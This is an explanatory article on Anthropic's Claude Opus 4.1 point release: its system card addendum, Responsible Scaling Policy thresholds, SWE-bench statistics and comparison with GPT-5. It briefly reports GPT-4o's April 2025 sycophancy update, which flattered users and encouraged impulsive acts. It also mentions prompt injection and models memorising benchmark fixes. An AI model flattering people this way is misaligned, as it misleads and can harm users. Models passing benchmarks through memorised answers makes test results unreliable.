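# Claude Opus 4.1: the August 2025 point release, its safety testing and its timing before GPT-5

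## What was released on 5 August 2025, and what makes a model update a point release

Claude Opus 4.1 is a large language model, a program that writes prose and computer code in response to requests. The American company Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4, which had come out 75 days earlier. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its rival model GPT-5 two days after Opus 4.1.

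Anthropic was founded in 2021. Its founders were former OpenAI employees who worried that OpenAI put speed and scale ahead of safety, according to *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025). By August 2025 the company had annual revenue of about $5 billion, and programming tools were a large part of its growth, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Anthropic unveils more powerful AI model ahead of rival GPT-5 release*.

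Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes. In 2025, Haiku was the fast, cheap model, Sonnet was the middle one, and Opus was the most capable and most expensive. Anthropic launched Opus 4 together with Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and aimed it mainly at coding and at work as an AI agent. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands or reading files and using each result to decide what to do next. One early customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, reported that Opus 4 had coded on its own for nearly seven hours.

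Developers support claims about a new model with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks graded by a fixed method so that different models can be compared. Anthropic led its case for Opus 4.1 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, on which the score rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

A system card is a developer's report on what a model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 runs to more than 120 pages. For Opus 4.1, the company published a 22-page supplement, the *System Card Addendum* (2025), which refers readers to the earlier card for methods and background.

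Both documents draw on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), rules that Anthropic first published in September 2023. Under the policy, the company commits not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which are graded by AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic released every Claude model before Opus 4 under ASL-2, the baseline. The ASL-3 Standard adds stronger protection against misuse, chiefly for biological weapons, and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because it had not established whether the model crossed the relevant danger threshold and could not rule it out. Opus 4.1 kept the same designation.

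### What customers received

Developers use Claude models through an API, which lets their software send requests to Anthropic's computers. Each request specifies a model by name, and the new model's name was `claude-opus-4-1-20250805`. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), says that paying Claude users and users of Claude Code, the company's command-line programming tool, also got the model on the day of release. Amazon and Google offered it through their cloud services, Bedrock and Vertex AI. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 now in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) calls it "a drop-in replacement for Opus 4", meaning that a customer need only change the model name. Anthropic recommended the switch "for all uses".

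The price stayed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A coding job that read 200,000 tokens of a customer's files and wrote 20,000 tokens of code would cost $3.00 for input and $1.50 for output. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called Opus 4.1 one of the most expensive models on the market, and in *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) he described the release as a surprise.

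Opus 4.1 stayed in service for exactly a year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as deprecated on 5 June 2026, when Anthropic stopped recommending it but it still worked, and as retired on 5 August 2026, when requests to it began to fail. Anthropic had retired Opus 4 seven weeks earlier, on 15 June. These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as does Google for the version it manages itself.

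### What a point release is

A point release is a small update to an existing model, marked by a change after the decimal point in its version number. Not every model with a decimal in its version number is a point release; Anthropic did not present Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7, for example, as a minor revision.

It helps to set the point release beside the other ways in which a model, or a user's experience of it, can change.

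| Kind of change | Does the model change? | What happens to the name? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generation | Yes, usually by a lot | New whole number | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| Point release | Yes, a little | New digit after the point | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 |
| Dated snapshot | Yes, by any amount | Same name, new date in the API name | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Unnumbered update | Yes, by any amount | Same name | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 |
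| New system prompt | No | Same name | Opus 4 on Claude.ai, 31 July 2025 |

If a developer doesn't announce an unnumbered update, users can judge whether the model has changed only from their own impressions.

The point release was a deliberate change of practice for Anthropic. Its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, told Bloomberg on the eve of the release that the company had been "too focused on only shipping the really big upgrades". Anthropic now releases an improvement when it is ready instead of holding it for the next generation, so customers who earn their living from coding tools get it months sooner. The drawback is that customers have to recheck their products more often, and Anthropic has to decide each time how much safety testing the change deserves.

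Point releases continued after Opus 4.1. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) gives the release dates as 5 February 2026 for Opus 4.6 and 16 April for Opus 4.7, 70 days apart. Opus 4.8 followed, and then Opus 5 in July.

### The system prompt changed in the same week

It is hard to tell from users' reports how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, because Anthropic had changed something else a few days before.

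A system prompt is text that Anthropic places at the start of every conversation on Claude.ai, its chat website, and in its phone apps. It gives the date, describes Anthropic's products and sets rules of conduct. Anthropic publishes these prompts and notes in the introduction to *System prompts* that updates to them do not apply to the API.

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025), the Spanish edition of the archive's page on the older model, contains English prompts dated 22 May, 31 July and 5 August 2025. The May prompt already tells Claude not to open a reply by praising the question. The July prompt adds instructions to examine theories critically instead of automatically agreeing with them, and to give honest feedback even when the user would rather not hear it. It also adds guidance on users who show signs of mania or psychosis, and on philosophical arguments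 that would lead Claude away from its principles. All of these instructions also appear in the first prompt for the new model, which Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) dates to 5 August.

Suppose, then, that someone talked to Opus 4 on Claude.ai in mid-July and to Opus 4.1 on 6 August, and found the second less flattering. The new weights could explain that, or the new prompt, or both together. Collecting a thousand such impressions would not help, because every one of those users went through both changes. What would help is to vary one thing at a time:

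- Send the same requests to both models through the API with the same prompt, or with none. Any systematic difference then comes from the model.
- Give Opus 4 the May prompt and then the July prompt. Any difference then comes from the prompt.

After 5 August, people could run a rough version of the first test on Claude.ai, because its prompts for the two models were by then nearly identical. Apart from product details, the main difference is that "person" replaces "human" in several places.

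Anthropic reports in the addendum that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, seemed about as common in Opus 4.1 as in Opus 4. If so, a drop in flattery on Claude.ai was probably due more to the prompt than to the model. The evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic based this on reading a selection of test conversations and did not measure sycophancy directly. Reports from programmers who used the API with their own unchanged prompts are better evidence about the model, because a new prompt can't explain the differences they saw.

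Users' impressions are weak evidence that a model has changed, even when only one thing could have changed. In August 2024, users complained that Claude had become less helpful. Anthropic replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the system running it. People bring different tasks on different days, and the same model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

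The archive's version of the Opus 4.1 prompt, dated 5 August, now contains a passage on even-handedness in political questions that is missing from an October 2025 copy of the same prompt. Anthropic probably added the passage later without changing the date.

### What Anthropic disclosed about how it made the model

The addendum contains very little detail about what changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In its most informative sentence, Anthropic says it "constructed" Opus 4.1 "in such a way" that it expected the model's behaviour to stay close to that of Opus 4, but it does not explain how. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports incremental improvements in reasoning and in following instructions.

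As with Opus 4, Anthropic trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, to help it resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or pop-up so that an agent will obey them. In reporting one behavioural test, Anthropic mentions that it tested versions still in training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones.

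In the addendum, Anthropic gives no information about the training data, the amount of computation or the method that produced the gains, or about whether it started from the finished Opus 4 and trained it further. Anthropic disclosed more in the May system card, though only in outline. It listed its data sources, including public web pages up to March 2025, material from paid contractors and conversations from users who had agreed to share them. It also named its main training techniques, including human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the training.

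Opus 4.1 is still most likely Opus 4 with further training. The Claude.ai prompts list the same knowledge cutoff for both models, the end of January 2025, and the price did not change, as one would expect if the models were the same size and built on the same foundation. But this is an inference from the outside, and a new model could have had the same cutoff and price.

The gap matters more than it might for an ordinary product, because Anthropic cited how it had built the model as its reason for running only a "lightweight" check of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The premise may well be sound, but outside readers cannot examine it and have to rely on the results of the reduced tests.

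### A large change under an old name

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 22 October 2024 fits poorly with the idea that version numbers follow the size of a change. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose 15.6 percentage points, from 33.4% to 49.0%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude models with computer skills* (2024). That is nearly eight times Opus 4.1's two-point gain on the same benchmark. The model also gained the ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes as reading screenshots and issuing commands to complete tasks.

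Yet Anthropic kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade met neither part of the definition of a point release above, because the change was large and the version number stayed the same. Anthropic had announced the upgrade openly, and developers could tell the two versions apart by the date in the API name. But anyone who read only that "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" had passed or failed a test could not know which model had been tested. The next Sonnet, released in February 2025, was 3.7, and Anthropic never released a 3.6.

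The case also helps explain Krieger's remark. Anthropic had released an improved model between generations before, but that one was a really big upgrade. The August 2025 release was new in that it was a modest improvement with its own version number.

### A harmful change with no number

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 presents the opposite difficulty. GPT-4o was the model that most people met when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

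Keeping the same name was routine. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) notes that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then received five major updates since its launch. For each such update, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals that score its answers. The April update combined several changes that weakened the main reward signal. One was a new signal based on user feedback, which probably made the flattery worse because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

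Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and limited user trials, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave their doubts too little weight. It later decided that problems with personality and behaviour should be enough to stop a launch, and Willison singled out the passage about this decision.

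A version number would hardly have prevented any of this, because the mistake was the decision to launch, and the model would have flattered people just as much under the name GPT-4o.1. A number would have had a smaller but worthwhile benefit: it would have shown users that something had changed and given researchers a fixed label for what they found.

The episode shows that "small" is too vague in the definition of a point release. An update can leave a model about as capable as before and still greatly change how it treats people. A developer who calls an update small should therefore have evidence about both the model's capabilities and its behavior. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.1 was a small change in both respects, and the evidence for one claim does not support the other.

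### What the number is worth to a buyer and to a safety tester

Many software projects raise the second number of a version only if programs written for the old version will still run on the new one. Engineers can check this against a written description of the interface. For a language model, that check covers the interface but not the content of the answers. Requests to Opus 4.1 had the same form as requests to Opus 4, so in that sense it was a drop-in replacement. But its answers were different, and a customer who had spent weeks adjusting instructions for Opus 4 had no guarantee that they would work as well on Opus 4.1.

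Anthropic recommended the upgrade for all uses in its announcement, but on its deprecations page it urges customers to test their applications thoroughly with a replacement model well before the old one retires. Testing first is safer, because one of the eight benchmark scores that Willison compared, for an airline's customer-service tasks, went down, while the other seven went up.

The version number is less useful to a safety tester as a measure of risk. Under the RSP, whether a model needs a new round of full testing depends on its measured capability and accumulated development work, not its version number. That seems right, because a developer chooses the name and could choose one that makes the update sound minor. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and Goldman and Nolan report that it was criticized for this. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier"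 model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Opus 4.1 has a similar version number, but it was released with 22 pages of documentation.

Testers use a model's name to identify what they tested, and for this the date is more useful than the version number. A result for `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` applies to one particular model, and others could repeat the test on that model for as long as Anthropic kept it running. Since August 2026 they can no longer do so through Anthropic's own service. The company concedes that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for comparison. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

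Willison's "favorite thing" about the model was its version number, because he thought an increase of .1 accurately reflected its capabilities. He pointed to the very small gains in Anthropic's benchmark table and the tiny changes in its safety measurements. He also ran his usual informal test, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and slightly preferred Opus 4's drawing.

The ".1" label is a fair reading of the published figures, nearly all of which came from Anthropic. The main evidence that the update was larger also came through Anthropic, whose announcement cites Windsurf, a maker of coding software. Windsurf found an improvement on its own test about as large as the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. If that test is a good guide to everyday programming, ".1" understated the improvement for the customers who used the model most.

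## How large the coding gain was, over Opus 4 and against GPT-5

Opus 4.1 solved 74.5% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, about ten more problems than Opus 4, which solved 72.5%. The difference could be a real improvement or mostly luck, and Anthropic did not publish the data needed to tell which. Tests by other people suggest a small real gain. In those tests, Opus 4.1 was about level with GPT-5 on this benchmark and behind it on longer software tasks.

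### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each problem in the benchmark starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change that somebody filed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The issues come from 12 open-source projects written in Python, and programmers on those projects had already resolved them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

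1. The tester puts the project's repository, meaning its whole collection of code, back to its state just before the fix.
2. The model gets the repository and the text of the issue.
3. The model searches the files, makes its changes and submits them as a patch.
4. The tester runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passed before the fix and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else.
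5. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. There is no partial credit.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as the Verified set.

Most of these tasks are small. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the testing company Vals AI, lists 194 at under 15 minutes of work, 261 at between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 at one to four hours, and three at more than four hours. A score therefore mostly reflects how well a model makes short repairs to well-known Python projects.

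### What the scaffold adds

A language model only produces text. Software called a scaffold runs the commands the model writes, sends back the results and determines when the attempt ends, so every SWE-bench score measures the model and scaffold together.

Anthropic tested all its Claude 4 models with the same simple scaffold, which had one tool for running commands and another for editing files by replacing text. It ran this test without extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. The two-point difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 should therefore come from the models and from chance.

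Comparisons between companies are harder, because a change of scaffold can easily move a score by more than two points. The SWE-bench team runs a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, in which every model works with the same minimal agent. Opus 4 scored 67.6% there, about five points below Anthropic's figure. Vals AI, using the same agent, got 69.0% for GPT-5, about six points below OpenAI's figure.

### Anthropic's results

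Anthropic published these scores for the two models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 72.5% | 74.5% | +2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs done at a command line | 39.2% | 43.3% | +4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 79.6% | 80.9% | +1.3 |
| TAU-bench, retail | Customer service for a shop | 81.4% | 82.4% | +1.0 |
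| TAU-bench, airline | Customer service for an airline | 59.6% | 56.0% | −3.6 |
| MMMLU | Questions in many languages | 88.8% | 89.5% | +0.7 |
| MMMU | Questions about images | 76.5% | 77.1% | +0.6 |
| AIME 2025 | High-school mathematics competition | 75.5% | 78.0% | +2.5 |

Terminal-Bench, the other coding test in the table, had the largest gain, so SWE-bench Verified is not the only evidence that coding improved.

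Some of the changes amount to fewer than two questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. The airline test has 50 tasks, so the only decline in the table is fewer than two tasks, which is too small a difference to conclude that Opus 4.1 was worse at serving airline customers.

The eight results together are somewhat better evidence than any one of them. If the models were equally good and each result were a coin toss, at least seven of the eight scores would rise about 4% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the results are not independent and Anthropic chose which benchmarks to show.

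### Could two points be chance?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for this kind of comparison and recommends publishing a standard error beside every score. Evan Miller worked at Anthropic, but the company's announcement of Opus 4.1, nine months after the paper, gives no standard errors, though the basic ones are easy to calculate.

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score that the model would get on the whole pool. When each question is simply right or wrong, the formula is

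SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For Opus 4, that is √(0.725 × 0.275 / 500), or 2.0 points. For Opus 4.1 it is 1.9 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² ) = √( 2.0² + 1.9² ) ≈ 2.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, runs from −3.5 to +7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a substantial gain. If the two models were equally good, a gap of at least two points in either direction would appear almost half the time.

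This calculation is too pessimistic, though, because the results are not independent. Both models attempted the same 500 problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the models on each problem:

SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r )

Here r is the problem-by-problem correlation between the two models' results. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.8 points to 2.0. r would have to be at least about 0.87 for a two-point gain to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

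It may be easier to think about the problems on which the models disagree. Problems that both solved, or both failed, tell us nothing about which model is better. Opus 4.1 came out ten ahead on the rest, and the question is how many of those there were. The splits below are hypothetical, and all of them produce the same two-point gain:

| Only Opus 4.1 solved | Only Opus 4 solved | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
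|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 92 | 2.8 points | −3.5 to +7.5 |
| 35 | 25 | 1.5 points | −1.0 to +5.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 points | −0.1 to +4.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.9 points | +0.3 to +3.7 |

The top row is roughly what we would see if the two models' results were independent. It is hard to believe that results for a model and its own minor update would differ on almost 200 of 500 problems. The gain becomes statistically significant when they differ on 26 or fewer, for example when Opus 4.1 alone solves 18 and Opus 4 alone solves 8.

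Finding the true row would require a list of the problems each model solved. Anthropic must have had such lists to calculate the totals, but the announcement gives only the totals.

### The same model can get different scores

The number of disagreements also depends on luck within each run, because a language model's output is partly random. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a 50-problem subset, lists two runs of Opus 4.1 with the same scaffold. One solved 54% and the other 68%, a difference of seven problems. The runs cost about $910 and $1,790, so something about the conditions may also have changed between them. Even so, the difference in scores suggests that a comparison based on one run of each model would look more like the second row of the table than the fourth.

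The remedy is to run each problem several times and average the results. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. Making K attempts at each question divides the second part by K. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a second attempt cuts the total variance by a third. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

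Anthropic probably averaged several runs. A single run on 500 problems can only give a multiple of 0.2%, and neither 72.5% nor 74.5% is one, so either the scores are averages or Anthropic rounded them to the nearest half point. If they are averages, the standard error is smaller than the single-run figures above, but we can't tell by how much.

However, the 500 problems come from only 12 projects, and problems from one project probably resemble each other. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, the ordinary formula can make a score look far more precise than it is. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one.

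A tester could find out whether Opus 4.1 is better at these 500 problems by running them enough times. But a customer wants to know whether it is better at other code, and 500 problems is a small sample for judging that. If the models disagreed in the proportions of the second row, a tester running each problem once would need about 2,300 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain.

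Anthropic was not unusual in leaving this out. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for these calculations, re-analyses a public ranking of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant.

### What independent testers found

The research group Epoch AI runs benchmarks itself instead of relying on developers' figures. The table combines scores from Epoch AI's page for Opus 4.1 and from Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. The second-to-last row is a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

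| Measure | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76% | 77% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 12% | 25% |
| METR time horizon | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 54 min | 3 h 23 min |
| Epoch's overall index | 143 | 145 | 150 |

Epoch found the same two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified as Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch uses 484 of the 500 problems, its own scaffold and a computer without internet access. It also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so that a model cannot look up the answer. The agreement makes it less likely that the gain came from a lucky run or a quirk of Anthropic's setup. But both tests used nearly the same problems, so the second does not enlarge the sample. Epoch's scores are also rounded to whole points, so its gain could be anything from about one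 point to three.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a software task a model can complete, using the time skilled people need as the measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The model usually works much faster than the people.

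By this measure Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by 14 minutes, or 14%, a modest gain for 75 days. METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the longest time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, which implies a rise of about 28% over the same period.

But time horizons are very imprecise. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.1, in August 2025, had a 95% interval from 50 to 195 minutes. METR (2026) stresses that the width of these intervals is a limitation of the method. The intervals exaggerate the doubt about which of two models is better, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both models. Miller makes the same point about paired comparisons. Still, a 14-minute difference is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

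Opus 4.1 did no better than Opus 4 on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, according to Håvard Ihle, who runs the benchmark.

If these results stood alone, I would read them as showing a small improvement in coding that is probably real but too small for most tests to detect.

### What the customers reported

The customers in Anthropic's announcement described a larger gain. GitHub reported better performance across most capabilities, especially in reorganising code across several files. The Rakuten team liked that Opus 4.1 found the exact place to correct in a large codebase without making needless changes. On its product page, Anthropic also quotes Kenta Naruse, a Rakuten engineer who saw tasks finish up to 50% faster with 45% fewer tool calls.

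Only Windsurf compared Opus 4.1's gain over Opus 4 with an earlier upgrade, from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Its chief executive, Jeff Wang, also put the Opus gain at one standard deviation on the company's junior-developer benchmark. Anthropic had reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 62.3% for Sonnet 3.7 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4, a gain of 10.4 points.

Windsurf's "one standard deviation" is hard to interpret because the company did not say what varied, and it published neither the tasks nor the scores. The gain could be large if the standard deviation measures the spread of scores among different models, but a gain of that size could easily be chance if it measures the spread among repeated runs of one model.

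Anthropic chose which customers to quote and would have left out any that tried the model early and noticed no difference, so three favourable reports are weak evidence of the typical customer's experience. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) also quoted Windsurf, which said that GPT-5 was the best model on its tests and made half as many tool-calling errors as other leading models. Both of Windsurf's statements may be accurate, but Anthropic and OpenAI each published the one that favoured their own model.

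The customers' reports still deserve some weight, because SWE-bench Verified records only whether the tests pass. A three-line patch scores the same as one that untidily rewrites three files, and a model gets no credit for finishing sooner. If Opus 4.1 improved mainly in tidiness and speed, as Rakuten reported, programmers would notice but the benchmark score would hardly change. Nobody has published a controlled comparison to confirm this.

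### Against GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, 0.4 points above Opus 4.1, and called it the state of the art. But the companies used different sets of problems. Anthropic counted all 500, while OpenAI left out 23 that did not run reliably on its computers and calculated its score from the other 477.

A score of 74.9% on 477 problems means about 357 solved. We can put limits on what GPT-5 would have scored on the full set:

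- If it had failed all 23 of the missing problems, it would have solved 357 of 500, or 71.4%.
- If it had solved all 23, it would have solved 380 of 500, or 76.0%.

Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside that range. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 missing problems to come out ahead. Neither extreme is likely, and if those problems were about as hard as the rest, GPT-5 would have kept its 74.9%. When Epoch checked how its own 16 exclusions affected GPT-5 mini, it found a change of only 0.1 points. OpenAI's omission therefore probably made little difference, but even a small difference matters when the lead is 0.4 points. That lead is also only a seventh of the standard error of the difference, which is again about 2.8 points.

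The companies also chose different settings for their models. OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and added a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, while Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking.

Tests that use the same setup for every model do not settle the order either. SWE-bench (2025) ran GPT-5 in its minimal agent in August 2025 and reports that it matched Claude Sonnet 4 at a much lower cost. Opus 4 was still ahead of GPT-5, and Opus 4.1 had not been tested. Wildeford's *GPT-5* notes that Epoch's first run placed GPT-5 below Opus 4.1. Epoch made major changes to its scaffold in February 2026, which raised scores considerably, and it now lists GPT-5 one point ahead. If new scaffolding can reverse the order, the benchmark gives no good reason to prefer either model.

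### Against GPT-5 on other tests

GPT-5 clearly led on most other measures. On AIME 2025, OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported 78.0% for Opus 4.1. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 85.7% and 80.9%. METR currently estimates that GPT-5 can complete software tasks nearly 80% longer than those Opus 4.1 can complete. Many of METR's tasks take people several hours, but few in SWE-bench Verified do, which may be why the models tie on SWE-bench Verified and not on METR's tasks.

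SWE-bench Pro is Scale AI's harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. According to Codesota's *SWE-bench*, both models scored about 23% on it, after scoring over 70% on the older test. This is another tie, though the scaffold again affects the scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher with OpenAI's own coding tool than with a plain command line, a gap larger than either model's total score in Codesota's comparison.

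*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, tested seven models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and reports. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. On 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human's or better, the highest share of any model, including GPT-5.

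All the researchers worked at OpenAI, so they had no commercial reason to favor Claude, but their result has several caveats. Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as page layout and slide design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The researchers used Claude through its app, to use its new file-creation feature, and gave GPT-5 a different set of tools. Many of GPT-5's losses came from formatting faults, and a better prompt raised its win rate by five points. The graders could also sometimes guess from the style of a piece of work which model had produced it.

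GDPval is good evidence that Opus 4.1 was a strong model for office work in autumn 2025. It doesn't show how much the update improved Claude, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not test Opus 4.

### What later turned out to be wrong with the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

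The most common fault was a test that required one particular solution. In a problem from the project Pylint, the hidden tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name, so a model can fix the bug and still fail because it named the function something else. Other tests checked for things the problem didn't ask for. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

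OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the problems and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of particular fixes from memory, and Opus 4.5 reproduced one programmer's comment word for word.

Scores have since risen to a level that is difficult to explain without such knowledge. If 82 of the 500 problems are nearly impossible to solve fairly, a fair score should be no higher than about 84%. On 1 September 2026 the top score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 97%. If that model faced the same faults, it solved at least 67 of those 82 problems. It may have memorized the fixes, or learned enough about the projects to predict what the tests required. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some problems impossible. Vals AI no longer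 runs the benchmark on new models, and Epoch labels it "Flawed".

These faults affect the two comparisons differently. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 probably share most of their training, so they most likely memorised the same answers, and any advantage from that largely cancels out. The bad tests may make the gain look smaller than it was. Opus 4 failed about 137 problems. If those included all 82 faulty ones, only about 55 fair problems remained, and solving ten more would mean solving nearly a fifth of them. The advantage from memorised answers may not cancel out between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, because Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models separately and either model could have seen more of the answers.

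## "Notably more capable": the rule that decided whether full testing was due

A small gain on coding benchmarks does not show whether a model has become more dangerous. Anthropic had a written rule for deciding when a new model needs full dangerous-capability testing, and it concluded that Opus 4.1 did not need it. That was probably correct, but part of the case rests on a measurement Anthropic did not publish, and the rule suits new generations of models better than small updates.

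### How the rule worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, provides for two stages of testing. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. If so, the new model needs a comprehensive assessment too. A model counts as notably more capable if it meets at least one of two tests:

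- The compute test: on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, the model has improved by the equivalent of 4 times or more in effective compute.
- The calendar test: six months' worth of fine-tuning, and of other methods for drawing more ability out of a model, have accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, may also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that meets neither test. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

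The rule applies only to the catastrophic risks that the RSP covers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the automation of AI research. It does not govern whether Anthropic should check an update for flattery or reward hacking.

Anthropic wrote this part of the policy when all its models were under ASL-2, and the stated purpose of the testing was to confirm that ASL-2 was still enough. Opus 4 was already under ASL-3, but Anthropic says later in the policy that it will keep conducting both kinds of assessment "as before" for more capable models. The same rule therefore applied to Opus 4.1 one level up, and the question was whether the model might need ASL-4.

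### What effective compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute and better methods both usually improve a model, and effective compute measures them on one scale. A K-fold gain in effective compute means that the new model performs as well as the old one would have if trained with K times as much compute.

Suppose a developer trains several models by the same method, each with twice the compute of the one before, and they score 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% on a biology test. Each doubling is worth five points. The developer then finds a better method, and a new model with no more compute than the smallest of the four scores 57%. Seven points is 1.4 doublings, so the gain in effective compute is

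K = 2^(7/5) ≈ 2.6

and the model is not notably more capable. At 60% it would have gained two doublings, or 4 times, and would need a comprehensive assessment.

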